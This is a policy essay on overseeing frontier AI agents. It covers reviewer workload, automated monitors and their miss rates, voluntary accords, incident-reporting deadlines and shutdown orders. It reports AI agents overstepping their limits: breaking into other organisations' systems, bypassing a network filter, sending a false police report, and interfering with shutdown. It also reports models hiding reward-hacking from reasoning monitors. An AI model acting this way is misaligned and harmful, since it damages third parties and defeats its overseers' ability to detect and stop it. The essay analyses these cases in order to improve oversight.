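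Experts may also lose skill by relying on AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Because the study was observational, changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But a law that required overseers to be tested only when they started the job would miss this kind of decline.

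### Reading what 1,200 agents wrote

In most of these experiments, a person judged one recommendation at a time. An agent may take hundreds of actions before it produces anything that looks like a decision, and a developer may run a thousand agents at once.

The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of the workload. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. At one minute each, reading them would take about 1,170 hours, or 146 eight-hour working days. Finishing within a five-day week would require about 30 people working full time. A short note would take less than a minute to read, but a long file of code would take far more. The estimate also leaves out the agents' private reasoning and the commands they ran.

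People pay less attention when problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. People missed the object 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent of the time when only one image in a hundred did. If reading agents' messages is similar, a reviewer who has seen 5,000 harmless ones may well miss the next dangerous one.

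Having an AI agent ask a person for permission before each risky action creates a similar problem, because people who approve almost every request have little reason to read the next one closely. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless.

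A reviewer could read a sample of the agents' output rather than all of it. The agents exchanged an average of about 58 messages and files each, so reading the output of ten agents chosen at random would take roughly ten hours. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. Once they had all joined, the chance that a random ten would include none of them was well under one in a thousand. A reviewer who read such a sample would almost certainly have seen evidence of the attack, but would still have had to recognise it.

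Random sampling works badly when only a few agents misbehave. If one agent in 1,200 were stealing passwords, a sample of ten would include it less than 1 per cent of the time. A check on the first day might also have been too early, before most agents joined in. A developer needs a way to choose what to examine besides picking at random.

### Using AI to supervise AI

The usual reply is that people can supervise agents through automated monitoring. Another AI system reads every message and command and sends the suspicious ones to a person. Human oversight then means setting the monitor's rules, investigating its alarms and deciding when to stop the agents.

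Automated screening can greatly reduce the amount of material people have to review. Claude Code can use an automated classifier to block dangerous actions, and in Anthropic's tests it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary ones. At that rate, a monitor screening 70,000 harmless items would raise 280 false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 23 hours, or one working day for three people.

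The same classifier's misses are a bigger worry. It failed to stop 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that occasionally deletes the wrong file. It is less reassuring for a large group of agents breaking into another company, though such a group would also give the classifier many chances to detect the attack.

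Monitors do better when they can read an agent's reasoning, the text many models produce while working through a problem. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, but 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. The finished code could look innocent, but the model often stated its plan openly in its reasoning.

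That advantage may not last, because in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If developers can't rely on an agent's reasoning, their monitors will have to depend more on its actions, which were weaker evidence in the 2025 experiment. Human reviewers face the same difficulty, since uninformative explanations don't help them either.

Baker and colleagues found that when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. A law that required reasoning logs to show no misconduct might therefore encourage training that makes the logs useless for detecting it. It would be safer to require developers to measure how much misconduct their monitors catch.

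Some controls do not depend on anyone understanding the agent. The Chinese experts described by Geopolitechs would rely on hard limits on computing power, spending and access to other systems. For example, a network can block every outside connection that a person has not approved, even if the agent's explanations are unclear and the reviewer is not alert. Such limits can fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did, but an attempt to get around one is a much clearer warning than a strange sentence in a log.

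### What a workable duty would specify

A law for frontier agents would need to be more specific than Article 14, first of all about the time that oversight takes. It could require developers to calculate how many alarms and samples their overseers will have to examine, and to employ enough people to examine them. If reviewing an alarm takes five minutes, one person can handle at most 96 in an eight-hour day without breaks or other work. A developer that expected 300 a day would have to hire more reviewers, improve the monitor or run fewer agents. The law could also require agents to pause when the queue grew too long, so that they did not keep working unsupervised.

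The overseer also needs authority to stop the agents without asking the manager whose project depends on them. A shutdown control is of little use if a night-shift employee has to wake three executives before using it. A workable rule would name who can stop which agents, protect that person from punishment for a reasonable mistake, and require a more senior employee outside the project to approve a restart. A company might limit the overseer to a temporary pause if a full shutdown could endanger patients or infrastructure.

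The competence an overseer needs depends on the task. Someone supervising agents in a security test needs to recognise an attack on a real company, while someone supervising a medical agent needs to know which drug doses are dangerous. Overseers should have information from sources other than the agent's account, such as network records or patient files. The Allegheny staff were able to correct bad scores partly because they used information other than the scores. Overseers should also do some work without AI, so that they keep the skill they are supposed to contribute.

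The law could require people to review a random sample of the agents' activity, including activity the monitor rated harmless, to find what the monitor misses. The sample should be larger when agents can reach the internet, communicate with one another or use real credentials. People should review it while the agents are running, since reading the logs a month later might explain an attack but would be too late to stop it.

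Testing the overseers is the most important requirement, but Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly include it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the difficulty of choosing between checklists, which take little effort but may prove little, and experiments, which take more and have to fit each setting. Airports already run a version of these experiments when they insert fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them.

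An independent auditor could do the same by planting disguised commands or unauthorised connections in an agent's records. If overseers caught 40 of 50 planted problems, their estimated detection rate would be 80 per cent, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. The auditor would have to repeat the test after major changes to the model or the monitor, and vary the problems so staff did not learn to recognise them. If the overseers missed too many, the developer would have to restrict what its agents could do until a new oversight arrangement passed the test.

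## The case for voluntary commitments and light regulation

Opponents of new binding rules think developers are better placed than legislatures to decide details such as staffing levels and test scores for overseers. A legislature that wrote these into law would have to revise them whenever the models or the monitors changed. An engineer at OpenAI can read the agents' transcripts and change a sandbox the same afternoon, while a legislature has to wait for the company's report, hold hearings and find a majority.

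Opponents also argue that a law written after an incident will fit only that incident, and the events of 2026 give them some support. A law passed in August would probably have dealt with agents that break into other companies' computers, because the Hugging Face attack had just been in the news. In October, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police. A law about hacking would probably have missed this, because sending a tip does not require breaking into anything.

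Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the AI Kill Switch Act a week after its introduction. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he describes the model behind the Hugging Face attack as "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". He thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law to stop an intrusion immediately. He also expects companies to settle for "a sort of false baseline of safety" by doing only what the law requires, "as opposed to competing on safety".

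METR's investigators later found that no person had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, which undercuts his description of the attack. The article also complains that Congress was reacting to a single incident, but Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed incidents of their own. His point about competition is better, but it assumes that customers can tell which developer is safer. Although customers can compare prices and test scores, they cannot inspect a developer's sandbox.

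Senator Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's AI kill switch bill, saying he wanted Congress to understand the technology before mandating kill switches. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, thinks he was right. Lack of understanding is a good reason to narrow a mandate that might cover medical software, but a weaker reason to delay incident reports, since Congress would learn about the technology by reading them.

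### What binding rules might cost

Rules with fixed costs are hardest on small companies. If an annual audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $2 million, a developer with $20 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.01 per cent. Large developers might welcome the expense if it kept competitors out. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", by which he meant that the company was frightening officials into writing rules that suited it.

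Most bills aimed at frontier models avoid this problem by exempting small companies. The AI Kill Switch Act and the fuller duties in California's SB 53 both start at $500 million in annual revenue. The cost argument is more convincing against the Sanders and Casar pause, whose threshold reportedly depends on computing power alone, so it could stop a start-up as easily as Google.

The other economic argument is foreign competition. "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems," Thierer says, so strict rules could put American developers at a disadvantage. He compares AI with commercial drones, for which the United States required years of approvals and paperwork while China was more permissive. Chinese companies came to dominate the market.

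The comparison is useful for judging a licensing system, which would also make companies wait for permission. It is much less useful for judging a duty to report an incident within 48 hours, which would hardly give a Chinese developer time to catch up. Chinese drone makers also had electronics suppliers close by, so regulation can't explain all of their success.

### Optional testing under Executive Order 14409

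The administration has taken the competition argument seriously enough to drop even a voluntary scheme. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes a draft order, with no penalties or licensing, under which developers could have shared models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it in May, but he called off the signing after Sacks relayed the industry's objections by phone hours before the ceremony. Trump explained that the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China".

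The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the 90 days to 30. Its opening section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified process that measures the model's skill at cyber operations. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days can therefore end well before the public gets the model. Because the threshold concerns cyber capabilities, a model that is poor at hacking but could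 help someone design a pathogen would apparently fall outside the scheme.

No company signed the order, and a developer can decline to take part without breaching any obligation. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing or approval requirement for new models. The section does not cancel licensing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Fable 5.

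Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, according to Fortune (2026). The White House discussed the voluntary framework with the leading companies on 4 August, but smaller laboratories complain that the rules are not public, Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), Stephen Pimentel calls the order "regulation's more exclusive cousin" because the tests and the threshold are secret and only a few companies deal with the officials who apply them.

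Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. But a small company cannot easily prepare for a standard it is not allowed to read. Light regulation can also favour large companies.

### The White House Accord

News reports use two names for the agreement that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The date, signatories and commitments are the same, so both names appear to refer to one document.

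Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the EU's Code of Practice, are not on the list.

Each company promised four layers of control:

- *Internal controls* to monitor what its models can do and to ensure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- *An internal team* to check that those controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
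- *An independent external auditor or evaluator* to assess the controls as well.
- *An independent committee of the board* to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The company chooses its own auditor, and the four commitments do not require anyone to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could get a good result if those controls worked as designed.

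The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the best case for this arrangement. An auditor may find a faulty procedure before it hurts anyone, and companies can hire a specialist without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the audit records would help a court tell recklessness from an accident. But the essay raises the questions of who decides whether controls are "robust", as the accord requires, and what happens when a new laboratory becomes important without signing.

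The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the agreement does not specify any consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, said "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing". The signatories were more open to regulation than he was, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

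On 3 December the companies and Trump's task force set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the January date. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but reports no known penalty for missing them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) uses Semafor's description, "nonbinding accord", which seems more accurate.

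Even so, the deadlines show that a voluntary agreement can put auditors in place sooner than legislation. If all six companies meet them, each will have an outside auditor about three months after signing. Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would give developers a year after enactment to hire an auditor.

Several of the same companies have also accepted the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements on responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles in Scotland. LaCasse reports that the principles include keeping humans in control, but that it is unclear whether they are binding. The accord at least commits its signatories to steps an outsider could verify, such as hiring an auditor by a certain date.

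### Have developers restrained themselves?

Developers stopped or delayed valuable work several times in 2026 when no AI safety law required it. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its September post *Path to Astra* adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

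OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in a training run had got around a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

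OpenAI took a commercial risk by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because shelving a flagship model gives competitors time to win its customers. The decision is also the best example of self-restraint preventing harm, because the company acted on test results before the public had access. Most of the other pauses came after something had already gone wrong. In each case, the company itself decided what to stop and when to resume.

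Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its main promise, a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's August pause shows that it will still stop some work without the pledge. But the new condition removes the promise when it would be most useful, in a close race between developers with inadequate safeguards. If every developer reasons this way, none will stop, even if all would prefer to. A binding rule could solve that problem among American companies, because none would fall behind the others by obeying it, but it would not solve the problem between American and Chinese companies.

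Late disclosure is a more practical failure. OpenAI did not promptly report the RubyGems incident in May. Anthropic told the public at the end of July about break-ins that went back to April, and it took about three months to disclose the false homicide report. Some of the delay came from developers not noticing the incidents, which a promise to report can't fix. But their failure to notice still undermines the claim that developers know their systems best.

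The administration has already moved away from voluntary disclosure. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force took its first "action" after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force told developers to report safety incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force has no statutory authority, so it is unclear what it could do to a company that did not report an incident.

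### How a promise can become enforceable

A company can face legal action for breaking a voluntary public promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. If a developer advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had never hired one, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a case even though no law had required the audit.

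Many of the accord's promises would be harder to enforce. A company that says it "aims to" hold a meeting has not clearly lied if the meeting never happens, and lawyers could argue for years about what makes a control "robust". The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. This kind of enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less, since a company that never claimed to have an auditor can't mislead anyone about having one.

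The penalty also usually comes late. The commission normally responds to a first deceptive statement by obtaining an order against the company, and it can seek civil penalties if the company later violates that order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating it.

Contracts can work faster. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to keep an outside auditor and report any security incident within two days, and could cancel or claim damages if the developer failed to comply. But Hugging Face could not have enforced a contract between OpenAI and a bank, so contracts mainly protect customers with enough bargaining power to insist on such terms.

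The federal government, a very large customer, could make the accord's four layers a condition of its contracts. A developer that knowingly lied about meeting them to get paid might then owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. This would not affect developers that sell nothing to the government. Companies that sell shares have another reason to be careful, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic applied to go public in October.

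### The FTC inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The inquiry covers the whole industry, and a senior official told Reuters that it includes METR as well as the developers.

On 14 October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, about safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the commission is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A spokesman said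 that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but would not say whether OpenAI was one of those companies.

By early November the commission had announced no formal action against either company. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models. Eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws in October, but that case concerns harm to minors who use ChatGPT.

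The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that logs showed the systems following instructions. His account of the facts resembles Thierer's and has the same weakness, but he also said that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots cause. An unfairness case would not depend on a broken promise or on whether the agents were following instructions. However, the commission would need to show substantial injury to consumers, and the victims of the 2026 incidents were mostly other organisations.

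Ferguson also helps lead the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. He is therefore in a good position to know whether the companies keep their promises, but he may be reluctant to announce that an agreement he helped carry out has failed. Few colleagues could press him to act. National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee* (2026) reports that only two of the commission's five seats are filled. Trump's nominee for a third, Christopher Mufarrige, already runs the commission's consumer protection bureau.

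## Whether an order can come in time and take effect

Supporters of giving government the power to shut down AI systems assume that officials will learn about a dangerous system in time to stop it, and that their order will stop it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that officials could use such a power quickly enough. Enough dates are known from the 2026 incidents to check whether they could.

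Before an order can take effect, the developer has to discover what its system did and tell the government, officials have to decide on an order, and the developer has to carry it out. A law that speeds up one of these four steps may achieve little if another remains slow.

### Where the time went in 2026

In the Hugging Face case, most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. The agents attacked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its agents until 20 July. Even if OpenAI had told the government immediately and received an order within an hour, the order would have come a week after the attack ended. Faster discovery would have helped much more. The agents began leaving notes for one another on 8 July, so a monitor that detected the notes then could have given OpenAI three days to end the test before the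 attack began.

The Medicare case was slower at every stage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent got into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September.

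The interval was 83 days in Australian time. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI discovered the breach, and at least 29 passed between the discovery and the email. The usual count of 84 days combines an American start date with an Australian end date. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long".

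According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. The company accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A full account is more useful than a vague warning, but in the meantime anyone else who found the same flaw in the portal could have used it.

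The Australian government then caused further delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia told the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived.

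No shutdown order could have prevented this breach, because it lasted about an hour and OpenAI took weeks to notice it. A prompt report would still have helped, because the agency could have repaired the portal sooner.

Most of Anthropic's delay also came before discovery. The company took about three months to find the earliest of its models' break-ins, then at most about ten days to tell the public.

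In the Fable 5 case, the last two intervals together took only about a day, but officials had an outside tip about a product on public sale. In the hacking cases, they would have needed to know what was happening inside a developer's own tests.

### Reporting deadlines in four texts

Legislators have focused on how soon an incident must be reported after it is discovered. The deadlines below come from the U.S. House of Representatives draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, the unofficial copy of the state law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the safety chapter of the EU's code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

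| Text and status | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | The company becomes aware of a covered incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (applies from 1 January 2027) | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
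| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

If the deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, they would have run from 12 August, when OpenAI noticed it, 54 days after it happened. The 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would have ended on 17 August, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 15 August. Even under New York's deadline, the report could have come 57 days after the breach.

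The event that starts the clock on a reporting deadline matters almost as much as the number of days allowed. A developer in California could spend a month deciding whether something was a critical safety incident and argue that it had not yet discovered one. That argument is harder to make in New York, where the clock also starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, therefore advises companies to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a reportable incident. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

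The definitions exclude more incidents than the deadlines do. New York uses the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident as California. It covers deaths, injuries and harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The Medicare breach would not have qualified. The Hugging Face attack might have, but only because some agents disguised their commands, and OpenAI could have argued that small disguises didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

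The Code fits both incidents better because it lists cyberattacks as a kind of serious breach with its own deadline. It also refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which helps the Commission argue that incidents during pre-release tests count. A signatory could still dispute whether a brief intrusion into a statistics portal was serious.

The Code also addresses OpenAI's reason for waiting. The first report needs only basic facts, such as the dates, the model involved, the harm and the company's response. The analysis of causes can follow, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A developer would have no reason to delay its warning until it understood everything. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers amend a report but don't divide reporting into stages.

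Cybersecurity law already uses shorter deadlines. Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre tells operators of critical infrastructure to report an incident that significantly affects the availability of their systems within 12 hours of learning of it. The UK government's *Incident reporting* describes a bill that would require a brief notice within 24 hours and a fuller report after 72. These rules mostly concern attacks on the reporting company's own systems, and a power company usually notices when its own network goes down. An AI developer may have to work out from millions of log entries that its agent entered somebody else's network. Discovery will therefore probably be slower, but that does not justify waiting 15 days once the developer knows.

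### What the deadlines leave out

A developer with poor monitoring could meet all of these deadlines, because none starts until the developer learns something. A developer that searched its logs every night would have more to report than one that never searched them.

The Code does the most to address this problem. It commits signatories to check police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases for signs that their models were involved, and to make it easy for outsiders to report incidents. If OpenAI had compared Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July with its own test records that day, it might have found its agents four days earlier. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they identify incidents, and let members of the public report incidents to the state. H.R. 9917 has no comparable provision. None of the four texts sets a time within which a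 developer must detect an intrusion by its own agents.

A useful rule would require developers to search for unauthorised connections at set intervals and would require tests of whether the searches work. If OpenAI had reviewed its June runs within a week, it could have told Services Australia about the portal before the end of that month. Legislators could also start the time limit when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident, although lawyers would then argue about what careful monitoring involves.

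The texts also don't require the developer to warn the victim. Under the reporting provisions, the developer first warns a government office, which may be in a different country from the computers the agent entered. Data breach laws may fill this gap when an agent takes personal information, but OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had done so in the Medicare case. Victims need the warning most urgently because they can fix the vulnerability and replace stolen passwords without waiting for an order.

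Officials face no deadline after the report arrives. California and New York can pass a report to other agencies but need not, and neither state's law authorises the office that receives it to shut down a model. New York's law requires large developers to name three people whom officials can contact, but it does not require the state to have anyone on duty at night to read a report. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue subpoenas and investigate abroad, which would help if a company withheld the facts, but the bill sets no time limit for the consultation and finding required before an order. In the EU, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO that the first step is always a request for information.

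H.R. 9917 would do the most to shorten the time between an order and its effect, because companies would have to keep their shutdown controls working and obey an order while appealing it. SB 53 has no such requirement. A California State Assembly analysis described an earlier version of SB 53 as "a disclosure requirement only" on this point, in contrast to the vetoed SB 1047.

### What an order can reach

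An order works best against a model hosted on the developer's servers. An agent needs a response from the model before each new step, even if the agent's other software runs on a customer's computer. If the servers stop responding, every agent that depends on them stops at its next step. Under H.R. 9917, officials could also have a single account suspended, which would stop that customer's agents and leave the rest running.

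Stopping the model does not undo what it has already done. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published stayed on a public registry for about an hour. If Anthropic had switched off the model after ten minutes, the package would have remained available until somebody removed it. Stolen credentials would likewise remain usable, and ordinary programs that an agent had started on other machines would keep running. An effective order would therefore have to cover the agent's accounts, files and scheduled jobs as well as the model.

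In some tests, models have interfered with shutdown instructions, so the means of shutting a model down should not depend on its cooperation. A developer can instead cut the network connection or stop the machines the model runs on.

Several companies may run the same hosted model. Anthropic, for example, has offered Claude through its own service and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the cloud company operates the servers, an order to the developer may not stop them. H.R. 9917 would treat a cloud company as a covered entity in its own right if it earned at least $500 million a year from the model. A host that earned $40 million would fall outside the bill, and officials would have to rely on the developer's contract with it. An order that named only the developer could leave the model running elsewhere until the developer's lawyers and engineers had contacted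 every host. California's experts want developers to agree on containment plans with their cloud providers, which would help because each host would know in advance whom to obey and what to switch off.

An order to the developer of an open-weight model can stop future updates and downloads from the developer's own site, but not the use of existing copies. As drafted, H.R. 9917 would probably not cover a developer that only published the weights, because such a developer would offer no hosted service, although the Secretary could change this when updating the definitions.

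Officials could still make an open-weight model harder to use by issuing orders to the companies that host it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so just loading it requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent those chips. An order to American cloud companies could stop many casual users and make it harder to run a thousand agents at once. It would do little to stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group with access to chips abroad. Compressed versions of the model would also need less hardware.

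Stolen weights are worse, because officials may not know who has them. Switching off all the developer's servers would not affect the thief's copy. Early warning is important because police and cloud companies might find the copy before it spreads. Yet SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. H.R. 9917 mentions a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but not a person who steals them. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious breach in which weights leave the company, whether a person took them or the model copied itself.

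### How long a withdrawal keeps a capability out of reach

If people are misusing a model, withdrawing it helps only until they can get the same ability elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months that December.

The time an order gains is roughly this gap minus the time the model has already been available. If officials withdrew a model one month after its release, they would keep its abilities out of general reach for about two more months by Epoch's estimate, or three to seven by the institute's. If they acted after four months, they would gain nothing by Epoch's estimate and at most four months by the institute's. Models that can run on a home computer take longer to catch up. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough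 for a single consumer graphics card matched the best models within about a year.

These estimates are about a year old or older, and the gap may have changed. They also measure general ability, so an open-weight model might catch up sooner at writing software exploits and later at biology. A competitor's hosted model might already offer the same ability, as Anthropic said was the case with Fable 5. An order against one company would then gain no time unless officials also restricted its rivals.

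A delay of a few months can still help. If a model has found a way into widely used software, the software's makers could fix the flaw before an equally capable open-weight model appeared. The delay would help less against a danger that takes years to fix, such as poor security at laboratories that handle pathogens.

The gap matters much less when the danger comes from what a particular system is doing. An order to stop OpenAI's agents during the Hugging Face attack would have stopped them even with a similar open-weight model available. Critics' claim that open models make shutdown orders pointless is therefore true of some kinds of misuse, but not of cases where a developer has lost control of its own agents.

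### What a sudden shutdown would cost

An order may also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a hospital's program for turning doctors' conversations into notes runs on a frontier model. When the model stops, doctors can write their own notes, but they will see fewer patients. A utility that uses a model to summarise maintenance reports could probably manage for a week. If it let the model schedule repairs and kept no other way to schedule them, it could be in trouble by the next morning.

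The July 2024 outage gives some idea of the possible scale. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined, and some of the affected services were used directly in patient care. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies about $5.4 billion.

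The comparison between the CrowdStrike outage and a model shutdown is uncertain. Technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, whereas a developer can restore a hosted model from its own data centre. Hospitals also depend on Windows for far more than they currently do on any one AI model. But the CrowdStrike fault lasted hours or days for most organisations, while Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days. The evidence from the Fable 5 shutdown is mostly anecdotal, such as the complaint by Legion LegalTech, the legal software company that sued over the order.

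Falling back to an earlier version of the model, as H.R. 9917 contemplates, would let customers keep the same supplier and much the same software. But the developer would need spare computing capacity to run the older model, and customers' instructions might produce different results on it. The older model might also have the same fault. If a jailbreak worked on three successive versions, falling back to the previous one would keep the hospital's notes running but would not remove the danger.

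Switching to another company's model avoids a shared fault but may overload that company. If a developer that handled 40 per cent of all requests went offline, its competitors would have to handle about two-thirds more requests. They could not expand that much in an afternoon, so they would need to know which customers to serve first.

The developer may not know who those customers are. The hospital buys its note-taking program from a software firm, and the developer sees only the firm's account. Under the House draft, the company would warn users only after the Secretary had issued the order. It would be better for hospitals and utilities to register in advance that they depend on the model and to practise switching to the backup, as hospitals do when they test their emergency generators. The draft's timetable makes this preparation harder, because the binding rule on shutdown controls is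 due 90 days after enactment, but the agency's voluntary standards for using those controls are due 180 days after enactment.

Hackers could also target the controls. Reason reports that a proposed "internet kill switch" failed in 2010, partly because people worried that it would create a single point of failure. A hacker who gained control of a shutdown system could cause the outage that officials were trying to avoid. Separate controls at each company, with a second person confirming any full shutdown, would be safer than one government system connected to all of them.

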